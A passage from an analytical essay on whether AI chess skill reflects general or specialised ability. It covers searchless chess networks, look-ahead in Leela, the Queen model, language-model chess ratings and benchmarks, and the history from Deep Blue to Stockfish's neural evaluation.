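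In a tournament among programs, the network again had an Elo rating of 2299, while Stockfish, at the setting that had produced the training data, had a rating of 2711. By the Elo formula, the network would score about 9% against Stockfish at that setting.

The network can't have memorised most of its answers. It got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, though only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in its training data. AlphaZero solved 95.6% of the puzzles with a search of 400 simulations per move.

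The network's input contained no record of earlier positions, so it could not account for draws by repetition. In a completely won position, several moves would fall into the top interval, so the network might switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had the search engine Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five had more than a 99% chance of winning.

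This is good evidence that a general type of network can hold much chess skill. It is weaker evidence than AlphaZero that a learner can acquire the skill by itself, because the network learned from a superhuman teacher and, as Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge, was unlikely to surpass it by much.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without searching might rely on a very large collection of local rules, such as "a rook on an open file beside the enemy king is dangerous", each reliable in the positions where it usually applies. Or it might carry out something like a short search as information passes through its layers in order. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same total number of weights and found that those with 8, 16 or 32 layers solved about 80% of a set of puzzles, while networks of two or four layers solved 55% and 41%. This fits the idea that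 the network looks ahead in several steps, but extra layers would also help it combine local rules.

More direct evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method. Many of its networks are transformers that treat each of the 64 squares as a separate item, much as a language model treats words, so researchers can tell which square the network's internal numbers belong to. In a technique called activation patching, they run the network on a position and again on a slightly altered one in which, for example, the best move no longer works. Then they copy the numbers for one square from the second run into the first. If the network's top move changes, those numbers mattered to its choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used a version of Leela that takes only the current position as input, because this makes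 altered positions easier to construct.

Erik Jenner and colleagues applied such methods in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They found that in some positions the network's choice of move depended on information at squares that would matter only later in the best line of play. This is some evidence of internal search, but a stored rule for a familiar combination could involve the same squares.

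*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied the same network and reported that learned priors (preferences for moves that tend to be good in similar positions) override its look-ahead. So the network may represent the right continuation but play a different move. This is less surprising because Leela, like AlphaZero, learns to reproduce a search's choices, and a rule of thumb is good enough wherever it usually agrees with the search. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and a network could well look ahead in some positions and rely on local rules in others.

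Even a perfect internal search would not show that Leela's networks have a general ability to plan. They were trained only on chess, and their look-ahead may be as specific to the game as Deep Blue's move generator was.

### Queen, a language model that reads a chess network

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built a model called Queen by joining a Leela network to SmolLM3, a small general language model with little or no training in chess. Queen has roughly 4 billion weights, with about 3 billion in SmolLM3, 240 million in the Leela network, and about 470 million in a "bridge" between the two.

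Each layer of the Leela network produces a list of numbers for every square in a position. At 16 points in the language model, the bridge weights the squares by their relevance to the next word and adds the weighted mixture of their lists to the model's internal numbers. A gate multiplies this mixture by a factor that starts at zero, so at first the bridge has no effect on what the language model writes.

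At first, the language model could not interpret Leela's numbers, so Bhaskar and colleagues kept both networks fixed and trained the bridge on questions whose answers a program could check. The first questions were about where the pieces stood, and later ones were about legal moves, captures and checks. The model then had to answer both kinds of question about positions up to eight moves ahead. By the end of training, it correctly answered 99.97% of questions about the current location of pieces and 96.07% of questions about moves and threats in future positions.

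Next, Queen learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI. At this stage it had a rating of 1782. Seven rounds of further training followed, each with the same steps:

1. Queen analyses a position and proposes three moves.
2. It analyses the position after each move afresh, from the opponent's point of view.
3. A program selects the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation, and another language model merges the three analyses into one explanation.
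4. Stockfish compares the new line of play with Queen's original one, and Queen trains on the explanations that pass.

This is minimax with written analyses in place of numbers, and as in AlphaZero, the network learns from the results of its own search. But Queen also had help from Stockfish, which supplied a good move whenever all three proposals were bad.

After the seventh round, Queen had a rating of 2697, well above general language models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 2201 in the same test. The rating comes from 32 games against eight engines. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) points out that none of the games was against a person and that the paper gives no margin of error. With so few games, the margin is probably at least 100 points either way, which could explain why the rating appeared to fall from 2539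 to 2434 in one round before rising again.

The Leela network, one of Queen's components, was rated 2987 on its own, so by the Elo formula Queen would score only about 16% against it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

### What the rating of 514 means

To find out how much the Leela network contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version of Queen without it. This version received the board as a written list of pieces and went through the same questions and examples. It was rated 514, which the Novaknown headline presents as Queen's rating with its engine removed.

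However, the experiment removed the network before the seven rounds of further training, and nobody repeated it on the finished Queen. The result should therefore be compared with 1782 rather than 2697. The 514 is also hardly a measurement, because it appears to be the lowest rating the test can give. C1-4B, a language model from another group, received the same rating after losing all 32 of its games.

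An excellent chess network is apparently useless to a language model that has not learned to interpret it. Another version kept the Leela network but skipped the questions that teach the model to read it, and it also scored 514. On tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 1.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the version without Leela and 73.9% for the version with both the network and the questions.

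The experiment therefore shows that this language model could not learn chess from written positions with this amount of training, but it does not show that language models need a chess network inside them. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained also takes positions as text and has less than a tenth as many weights as SmolLM3, but it learned from billions of examples.

To rule out that Queen simply repeats Leela's choice and makes up a reason for it, Bhaskar and colleagues also tested 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves. Queen disagreed with Leela in 538 of them. I don't think this settles the matter, because Leela's preference among such moves may be slight, and a small loss of information in the bridge could change which one Queen picks. It would be stronger evidence if Queen sometimes found the only good move in positions where Leela missed it.

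Queen's explanations are much less reliable than its moves. In one published analysis, it recommends moving the queen to c2, which may well be right, but describes Black's knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. GPT-5.6 Sol graded Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own 3.61. Sol is not an impartial judge of a rival model, but the mistake about the knight suggests that Queen's low score has some basis.

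Queen is more of a single system than a program that passes chess positions to Stockfish, because its language model has to interpret the Leela network and write the move itself. But much of its skill comes from that network, which learned only chess. The tests also covered only chess, so they don't show whether training preserved or improved the language model's other abilities.

### High puzzle scores and brittle skills

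Many claims that a language model understands chess rest on how well it solves puzzles. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested such claims with KinGPT, a network with 25 million weights trained on positions paired with their best moves. After training on 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles, KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6% of positions from puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion weights trained on chess games, commentary and websites, found one in 27.9%.

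KinGPT also got more first moves right than C1-4B on 20 types of puzzle (70.3% against 53.6%), although the two models were tested on different samples. Since KinGPT can only suggest moves, Tang argues that a high puzzle score is poor evidence of a deeper understanding of the game. C1-4B's results in the Queen tests support this, since it avoided a serious mistake on the first move of 43.2% of tactical puzzles but lost every full game.

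Tang varied the training data and the wording of the question but left the positions unchanged. A version of KinGPT trained only on 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games found a correct move 2.2% of the time. Tang suggests that skill at puzzles may not come easily from training on games. However, this training set was about 240 times smaller than the set of puzzles, so the amount of data may have mattered more than the kind. Ruoss and colleagues trained a 9-million-weight network on only the best moves in positions from ordinary games, and it solved 65.7% of puzzles.

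The results on question wording are more damaging. ChessGPT's developers had reported that its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the question stated how many moves away checkmate was. In Tang's test it rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%. In two general language models, the same hint raised OpenLLaMa's share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% but lowered RedPajama's from 19.3% to 3.1%. A model probably does not have a firm grasp of the rules if an extra sentence can change its share of legal moves this much.

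Tang recommends pairing a general language model with a program that checks each move and explains what was wrong with it. With up to ten attempts per position, this raised RedPajama's accuracy from 1.2% to 21.2%. But the program also lists the legal moves, and such positions have perhaps 30 to 50 of them. Ten different random guesses from a list of that length would include a single correct move 20% to 33% of the time, so the checking program probably accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

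### From chess to logic puzzles

If chess draws on abilities that other tasks share, training on chess should also improve performance on those tasks. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ChessArena* with Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion weights. They first fine-tuned it on conversations about chess and on selected reasoning from games between language models, then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers for each position, Stockfish judged the moves, and training made the better answers more likely.

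The model became much better at chess, though it started from a very low level. Its rating in a pool of language models rose from 1335 to 1776 when it had a list of legal moves to choose from. A player that moved at random was rated 1524. The share of puzzles the model solved rose from 1.4% to 10.5%.

Liu, He and colleagues then gave the model six tests that had nothing to do with chess. They also trained versions that practised mathematics instead of chess in the reinforcement learning stage, with or without the chess fine-tuning beforehand. The scores are percentages:

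| Training | Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Programming (BigCodeBench) | Predicting what code does (CruxEval) | Reading (DROP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 85.2 |
| Chess fine-tuning only | 30.4 | 15.4 | 27.5 | 41.4 | 68.0 | 82.8 |
| Chess fine-tuning, then chess practice | 48.0 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 | 83.6 |
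| Chess fine-tuning, then mathematics practice | 42.4 | 19.7 | 25.2 | 39.4 | 73.3 | 84.1 |
| Mathematics practice only | 28.0 | 21.3 | 25.2 | 42.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 |

ZebraLogic is a set of puzzles that involve working out from a list of clues who lives in which house, what job they have and so on. Full chess training nearly doubled the overall score, and raised the score on medium-sized puzzles from 12.1% to 55.4%. Scores on the other five tests barely changed. The mathematics test has 30 problems, so the gain of 0.7 percentage points is about a fifth of a problem. One programming score stayed exactly the same, although Liu, He and colleagues list it among the improvements, and the remaining three scores fell slightly.

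Mathematics practice alone raised the ZebraLogic score only to 28.0%, but mathematics practice after chess fine-tuning raised it to 42.4%. Most of the gain in logic therefore required chess fine-tuning followed by some further practice, but not reinforcement learning on chess.

The fine-tuning material included language models' written reasoning about their moves. In sample answers to the logic puzzles, the trained model took the clues in order, tried possibilities and checked the result, whereas the original model jumped to a wrong answer. The benefit may therefore have come from learning how to set out an argument, with chess only the subject of the examples. Liu, He and colleagues also switched off the model's longer "thinking" mode and limited its context to about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which could have exaggerated the benefit.

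Fine-tuning another copy on equally careful reasoning about a subject such as cooking or contract law would show whether chess matters. Without that comparison, the clearest sign that chess itself contributes is the fairly small difference between 48.0% and 42.4%. Mathematics practice alone gave better results than full chess training on four of the other five tests and equal results on the fifth.

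### From small games to mathematics

Other researchers have found broader gains from much simpler games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (played with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, writes out its reasoning before each move and receives a reward of 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game.

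The player who moves first often has an advantage, and a model could receive credit for a win that it owed mainly to its role. The training method therefore keeps a running average b of the results R for each role in each game, and learns from the difference:

A = R − b

If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a draw as −0.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

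Liu, Yu and colleagues measured the effect on eight tests, mostly of mathematics. Self-play on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. A larger model in the same family gained 10.1 percentage points from self-play, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points.

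Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the smaller Qwen model to 43.4%, almost the full gain. The two players can face only 12 different situations between them, so the little there is to know about the game can't explain the improvement in mathematics. Liu, Yu and colleagues point to habits such as going through cases one by one and calculating expected values, which they found in the models' reasoning about both games and mathematics.

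That explanation is plausible, but almost any practice that rewards finished, well-formed answers might also raise the scores of a "base" model, which has learned to continue text but has had little training in answering questions. The small gain for Llama fits this second explanation. But a model already trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks also benefited from the games, which suggests that the games taught at least some models more than how to present an answer.

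*Stratagem* (2026) builds on this method by encouraging patterns of reasoning that should be useful beyond a single game. With an instruction-tuned model, it scored 6.6 percentage points higher than SPIRAL on a 30-problem mathematics competition and 7.5 points higher on a 40-problem one, which amounts to two and three extra problems. On programming, it scored only 0.3 points higher. Training on several games gave the best result on six of nine tests, but training on a single game sometimes did better when the game and the test required similar skills. The variety of games may matter for the same reason as in DiscoRL.

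These experiments make it likely that practice at games can improve a language model's reasoning in other areas, but they are not evidence that skill at chess does. Training a model to play chess well may even be a poor way to get the benefit. A model that learns to choose moves directly, like the one Ruoss and colleagues trained, doesn't have to write out reasoning that it could reuse in algebra.

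To support the one-system reading, researchers would have to find abilities that chess and other tasks share inside one trained model. They could take a language model that plays chess well, then locate and disable the parts it uses to look ahead. If the model also became worse at planning a journey or a proof, but kept its vocabulary and factual knowledge, that would strongly support the reading. If only its chess got worse, the model would be closer to a collection of separate skills. Leela's networks can't be used for this test because they only play chess. Queen could be used in principle, but if it looks ahead mainly in its Leela component, disabling the look-ahead would probably affect only chess.

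## How well language models not built for chess play it

Companies offer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 mainly for writing, programming and answering questions, so their chess results are a better test of the one-system reading than those of Queen and other models trained for the game. In 2024, general-purpose models could not beat an opponent that moved at random. By November 2026, the best of them had ratings typical of strong club players, although some otherwise capable models still played very badly.

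### Choosing moves in conversation

In 2024, Maxim Saplin began testing chat models against a player that picks legal moves at random. No model won a game in the first round. A random player does better, beating another random player about 10% of the time when playing White.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, extended the test to more than 50 models. Each move begins a new conversation with no record of the game so far. The model plays Black and can ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it gives three invalid replies in a row or has not moved after ten exchanges. A game is drawn after 100 moves by each side.

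The results depended mostly on whether a model was a *reasoning model*, one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average and the others 0.7%. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won every game. Of the games played by non-reasoning models, 71.9% ended because the model broke the rules of the conversation, and most of the rest were draws.

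Many of these failures had little to do with chess. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9% against the random player, but 78.9% when Kolasani and colleagues passed its suggestions, along with those of a weaker model, to a third model that followed instructions reliably. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, improved from 73.3% to 96.7% when the prompt already included the board and the legal moves, so that it only had to choose a move.

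The strongest models then played Dragon, an engine whose skill levels correspond roughly to ratings on chess.com. At its low setting, o3 received an Elo rating of 758, compared with 611 for the site's average user. This rating fits the results poorly. It includes 35 points to compensate for always playing Black, and without them the Elo formula predicts a score of 94% against Dragon's weakest level, rated 250, and 46% against the level rated 750. o3 actually scored 82% and 72%. It did badly only against a level rated 1375, where it scored 3%. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Kolasani and colleagues counted a reply that took too long as a loss, so a model could lose on time to even a weak opponent. The rating may therefore reflect response times as well as chess skill.

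### Kaggle Game Arena and ratings anchored to engines

Kaggle, a company owned by Google, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament for eight general models. All four quarter-finals ended 4–0 (Pinhata, 2025, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*), and o3 won the event. The tournament was mainly for show. According to Chessdom, the actual ranking was based on more than 40 games between every pair of models, played using only text, without tools or any check on their moves. Google acknowledged at the launch, in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, that Stockfish or AlphaZero would beat every one of the models "without a doubt".

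By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two chess ratings, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says they play by pattern recognition and a kind of intuition, as people do, and notes that their written reasoning refers to pawn structure and king safety. Those references are weak evidence of how the models choose moves, because any model trained on chess books can use the same terms.

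Kaggle's ratings compare language models only with one another, so they do not show how strong Gemini 3 Pro is by any outside standard. *LLM CHESS* avoids this problem by including Dragon. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a list covering models released up to November 2026, avoids it with fixed points that include the engine Eubos and several versions of Maia, a network trained to play like people of a particular strength. Models receive the position and all earlier moves. After an illegal move they get one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game.

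| Player (reasoning setting) | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos | 2357 | fixed | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| Maia-1900 | 1816 | fixed | 262 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
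| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest) | 501 | 359 to 643 | 55 |
| Random player | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 |

The list does not include GPT-6.2 Astra. The leaders have played so few games that their order could easily change, but the improvement since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance. In 2025, general models still lost to Maia-1100, which plays like an amateur. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2130 in official over-the-board play. The performance reading is still false for these models, because even Eubos, a modest engine by today's standards, has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other.

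The two anchored scales rate a random player differently. The list assigns it 400, the lowest rating Lichess allows, while on the *LLM CHESS* scale it comes out at −122. As a result, o3 has 1334 points on the list and 758 on the *LLM CHESS* scale, but its lead over the random player is similar on both, at 934 and 880 points.

Language models look much weaker on other tests. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, July 2026) described them as "barely at the novice level" based on ChessBench, which also measures whether a model keeps track of the board. Some models moved pieces through other pieces, which no competent human player does. In the Lichess-based ranking, models see the current position before every move, and over 99% of the leaders' moves are legal. A model could therefore choose good moves when shown the position and still be unable to keep track of a game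 without seeing the board. Human players need both abilities, but a model needs only the first to win games under the ranking's rules.

### The old model that outplayed its successors

The oddest entry in the table is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. It does no reasoning before it answers, yet it is rated more than 1,600 points above GPT-4 and more than 1,100 above GPT-5.5, which came out two and a half years later. The blogger Dynomight drew attention to it in November 2024, after finding nearly every other language model terrible at chess.

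The leading explanation concerns the format of the prompt. This model is a *completion model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the record of a game so far, it has to produce the next move, the same task it was trained on with every game record in its training data. The other OpenAI models in the table are *chat models*, trained further to respond to a user's messages, and a request for a chess move in a chat does not look like a game record. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) recounts how Dynomight tested this idea with extensive changes to the prompts for GPT-4o, a chat model. GPT-4o played much better when it had to repeat all the moves of the game before adding a new one, which recreates the text of a game record.

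Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's training data contained unusually many chess games. This could explain why its completion model did better than other companies' models, but not why its chat models did so badly. Chat training may also have damaged the skill, though GPT-4o's improvement suggests that some of it survived and the usual prompts didn't bring it out.

The rating of −500 for gpt-3.5-turbo mostly reflects illegal moves. Only 47.8% of its first attempts were legal, compared with 99.6% for the instruct model. If its second attempts were no better, gpt-3.5-turbo would forfeit on about 27% of its turns and have a 4% chance of getting through ten moves.

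This evidence fits poorly with the one-system reading. The instruct model's skill was real, but it seems to have depended on one kind of text. If chess drew on the abilities that GPT-4 uses to solve problems in other subjects, GPT-4 should have played better than its predecessor in any format.

### How much the prompt can change

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, measured how much changing the prompt, without retraining the model, helps language models solve chess puzzles. They used six programs to search automatically for better prompts for eight models. Each search started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The models also received the position and a list of legal moves. The searches used half of the 1,118 puzzles, and the final test used the other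 half. A model got credit for a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%. Its best prompts were short and consisted mainly of solved examples, with some chess advice. Four of the eight models did not improve significantly under any of the six programs. One program that adds examples to the prompt lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

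Prompts that worked well for one model often worked badly for others. The best prompt for Flash Lite made five of the seven other models worse. Flash Lite's improvement also did not clearly carry over to games. Lesort and colleagues had the models play up to ten moves against Stockfish from the initial position and from eight common openings. With the improved prompt, Flash Lite's moves were on average 0.53 pawns worse than Stockfish's choice, compared with 0.56 before, a difference well within the margin of error.

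With the original prompt, scores ranged from 5.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 55.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much larger difference than any gain from better wording. The larger effects in *LLM CHESS* and in Dynomight's experiments came from changing what the model had to do in the conversation or what text it had to continue. A low chess score can therefore seriously underestimate a model's ability if the test format is unsuitable, but advice in the prompt is unlikely to turn a weak player into a strong one.

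### Whether chess follows general ability

If a model's skills draw on shared abilities, models that are good at mathematics and programming should also tend to be good at chess. Kolasani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between chess ratings and scores on a programming test, where 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line and 0 means that they show no such tendency. Their reported p-value of 0.089 implies that they tested only seven models, so the true correlation could be much lower or higher.

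Researchers usually look for shared abilities with *factor analysis* or the closely related *principal component analysis*, which measure how much of the variation in many scores a single number per model can explain. Suppose many models take tests in mathematics, programming and chess. We rescale the scores on each test so that their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1, which makes the total variance 3. Suppose also that mathematics and programming scores have a correlation of 0.7, but chess scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with each of them.

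Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here the weights are 2/3 for mathematics, 2/3 for programming and 1/3 for chess, and the variance of the sum is

(4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) + 2 · (4/9) · 0.7 + 4 · (2/9) · 0.2 = 1.8.

The component accounts for 80% of the variation in mathematics and in programming but only 20% in chess, which averages to 60% overall. If chess also had a correlation of 0.7 with the other two, the overall share would be 80%. Chess can therefore be mostly a separate skill even when the overall share is large, so one has to look at chess itself.

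Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one component explained about 80% of the variation among language models on a set of standard tests, none of which was chess. In a later comparison of 19 models on five tests, the share was 90%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because with only five tests one component would explain 20% even if the tests had nothing in common.

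The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model m a capability C and each test b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b))).

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the test in place of the opponent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension approximates the results of 39 tests very well, with a smaller second dimension jokingly named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. In a separate analysis of 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. If every pair had that correlation, one component would account for (1 + 16 · 0.73)/17, or about 75%, of the variation in the rankings.

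The number of factors is less certain. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies have found one, two or three, partly because each examined a different generation of models.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move. A program generated the positions for the test so that models could not have seen them before. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists *Chess Puzzles* among the 59 tests behind the current index. Chess is therefore a small part of the index, but its inclusion alone does not show that chess scores closely follow the index.

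Among Google's models, those with higher scores on Epoch AI's index also have higher Lichess-based chess ratings, but this does not hold when other companies' models are included. The best chess ratings are 345 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 146 on the index, 1866 for Gemini 3 Flash, which scores 151, and 2178 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 155. However, GPT-5.5 is rated about 800 points below o3, which is a year older, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 1010, is rated far below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. General ability evidently helps, but a model's training and the format of the test can matter more.

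### What a common factor may reflect

Skills can share a common factor without sharing a mechanism. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, although neither contributes to the other. Similarly, newer language models are usually larger and have trained on more text of every kind, including more chess, so their scores in chess and law could rise together even if the two skills used entirely separate parts of the network. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which produces high correlations.

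Human results suggest that the factor describes these models more than it describes the tasks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people find the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. A single scale cannot rank people and models correctly on both tests, so the paper replaces it with four.

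Comparing a model with itself avoids this objection. Gemini 3 Pro has a chess rating of 623 at its medium reasoning setting and 1963 at its high one. The network and its training data are the same at both settings, so the extra reasoning must explain the difference of more than 1,300 points. Raising this setting also helps models with mathematics and programming. This is probably the best evidence in these ratings for the view that chess and other skills come from one system.

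If a model plays better chess when it reasons for longer, that is not conclusive evidence of general ability, because it might have learned a way of reasoning that is useful only for chess, and companies publish little about how much chess their training includes. The improvement is also far from universal. GPT-5.5 was rated 523 at its low reasoning setting and 501 at its highest, so additional reasoning made no measurable difference.

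### Models that write their own players

In all these tests, the language model has to choose the moves itself. In ordinary use, a model with access to a computer could run Stockfish instead and play better than any human. That would be sensible, but all the chess skill would come from Stockfish, so the result would support neither the one-system reading nor the performance reading.

Writing a new engine is a more interesting case, because the model also has to supply the specialised program. In *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) gave each of ten general models one hour to write a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*. The models could compile their code, run practice games against programs of different strengths and read summaries of those games. Each model did this five times, and the 50 resulting programs then played against each other and against nine strong programs written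 by people and three simple demonstration programs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied for first among the ten models, with GPT-6 Sol close behind and the others well back.

The procedure resembles AlphaZero's training in that the player improves through practice games, but the model revises a program it can read, whereas AlphaZero adjusts millions of weights. An hour is enough because the model can already program and presumably has some knowledge of *StarCraft*. The resulting program is a specialist like Deep Blue, with the model in the role of IBM's engineers. Genesereth asked whether the intelligence lies in the specialised program or in its programmer. Here it lies fairly clearly in the programmer, because the same model can also write a spreadsheet or a chess engine.

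This supports the one-system reading for programming, since one trained system can write players for many games. It does not show that playing chess and playing *StarCraft* share anything beyond the ability to write code, and the finished programs share nothing with the model's other skills. The test of the performance reading would be whether a general model could write an engine, without copying existing ones, that matches Stockfish on the same hardware.

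## When general methods have overtaken specialised ones

The performance reading concerns tasks of every kind, and writing an engine as strong as Stockfish is only one of them. The history of AI offers evidence from many others. General models have overtaken a specialised one in programming competitions and at least caught up with specialised ones in competition mathematics. Specialised systems lead in chess, and they produced the big advances in protein structure prediction and hurricane forecasting.

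People disagree about this history partly because "general" can describe a method or a system, and a system that wins using a general method may still do only one thing. Deep Blue used minimax search, which works for any two-player game with clear rules and no hidden information, but Deep Blue itself played only chess. AlphaZero's learning method is also general, but each network it trained played only one game.

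### Sutton's lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument that general approaches win. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that methods able to use more and more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

His argument starts from the falling cost of computation. Computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so the easiest way to improve a program is to add what people know about the task. Over a somewhat longer period, computing power grows enormously, and search and learning can use all of it. The added knowledge then stops helping and may even get in the way, because it makes a program more complicated and harder to scale up.

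Sutton gives four examples. In chess and Go, search and learning beat programs based on human understanding of the games. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with neural networks.

Sutton chose these examples with hindsight, and the general approach won in all of them. A fair test would also count general methods that received more computation and still failed. The lesson is vague about time. Sutton expects the change to come "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", but 23 years passed between NeuroChess and AlphaZero. He also grants that modern vision networks still have convolution built in, which is an assumption about images. So his examples support building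 in less knowledge and making it more general, but they don't support building in none.

### Deep Blue's search and its chess knowledge

Sutton writes that the methods that defeated Kasparov in 1997 were based on "massive, deep search", and that this dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

The 1991 panel on chess and AI, which Levinson and colleagues recorded, partly confirms this. Schaeffer predicted that conventional methods would not beat the world champion in a match for a long time, and said it was easy to set up positions that a computer would not understand even if it ran 1,000 times faster. Another panellist, Tony Marsland, thought a computer might need up to 25 years to win a 12-game match. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Both panellists had underestimated search, as one would expect from Sutton's account.

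But Deep Blue relied on hand-tuned chess knowledge as well as fast search. It had 480 special chips and examined an average of 200 million positions per second, but its designers called chip speed secondary in slides for the Hot Chips conference. They wanted to include every evaluation term from chess books and add terms for every known weakness of computer play. Between the 1996 match, which Kasparov won, and the 1997 rematch, they redesigned the evaluation function and increased its features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. The new machine also searched roughly twice as fast. Nobody can tell from two short matches how much of the improvement came from speed and how much from knowledge.

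Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, had told the same panel that expert advice was sometimes harmful. Strong players had revised the evaluation function of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, several times without much improvement, and some of their changes had made it worse. Hsu proposed that people only name the important features, such as isolated pawns, and let statistics from good games determine most of the details, including how much each feature should count. Deep Blue's engineers relied on statistics far less than he proposed. Deep Blue's victory is good evidence for the power of search, but it is not an example of a general method winning without specialised knowledge.

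### Stockfish's neural network

Stockfish came much closer to Hsu's proposal, though not until 2020. Its original evaluation function combined chess concepts that experts had written by hand and tuned through huge numbers of test games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the small neural network that the developers added in August of that year. They trained it on millions of positions, each with an evaluation from a search of moderate depth.

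NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". Each piece has a list of numbers that depends on its square, and the first layer adds these lists together. After a typical move, the program subtracts the list for the piece's old square and adds the list for its new one, instead of recalculating everything. An ordinary processor can therefore evaluate positions fast enough for a deep search.

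In a test of 60,000 games, the version of Stockfish with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264 against the version with the handwritten function, a score of 63% or a lead of 93 Elo points. Both versions used the same search, so this is an unusually clean comparison between learned and handwritten knowledge. In 2024 the developers removed the handwritten function altogether in version 16.1.

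This part of the history fits Sutton's lesson very well, but the developers kept using their knowledge of chess. Stockfish 18 gave the network extra inputs that indicate which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, from September 2026, removed some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Each version gained up to about 45 Elo points over the one before, though both also included other improvements. People still suggest which features the network should consider, and training determines how much each one counts. Hsu recommended roughly this division of labour.

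### Stockfish against Leela

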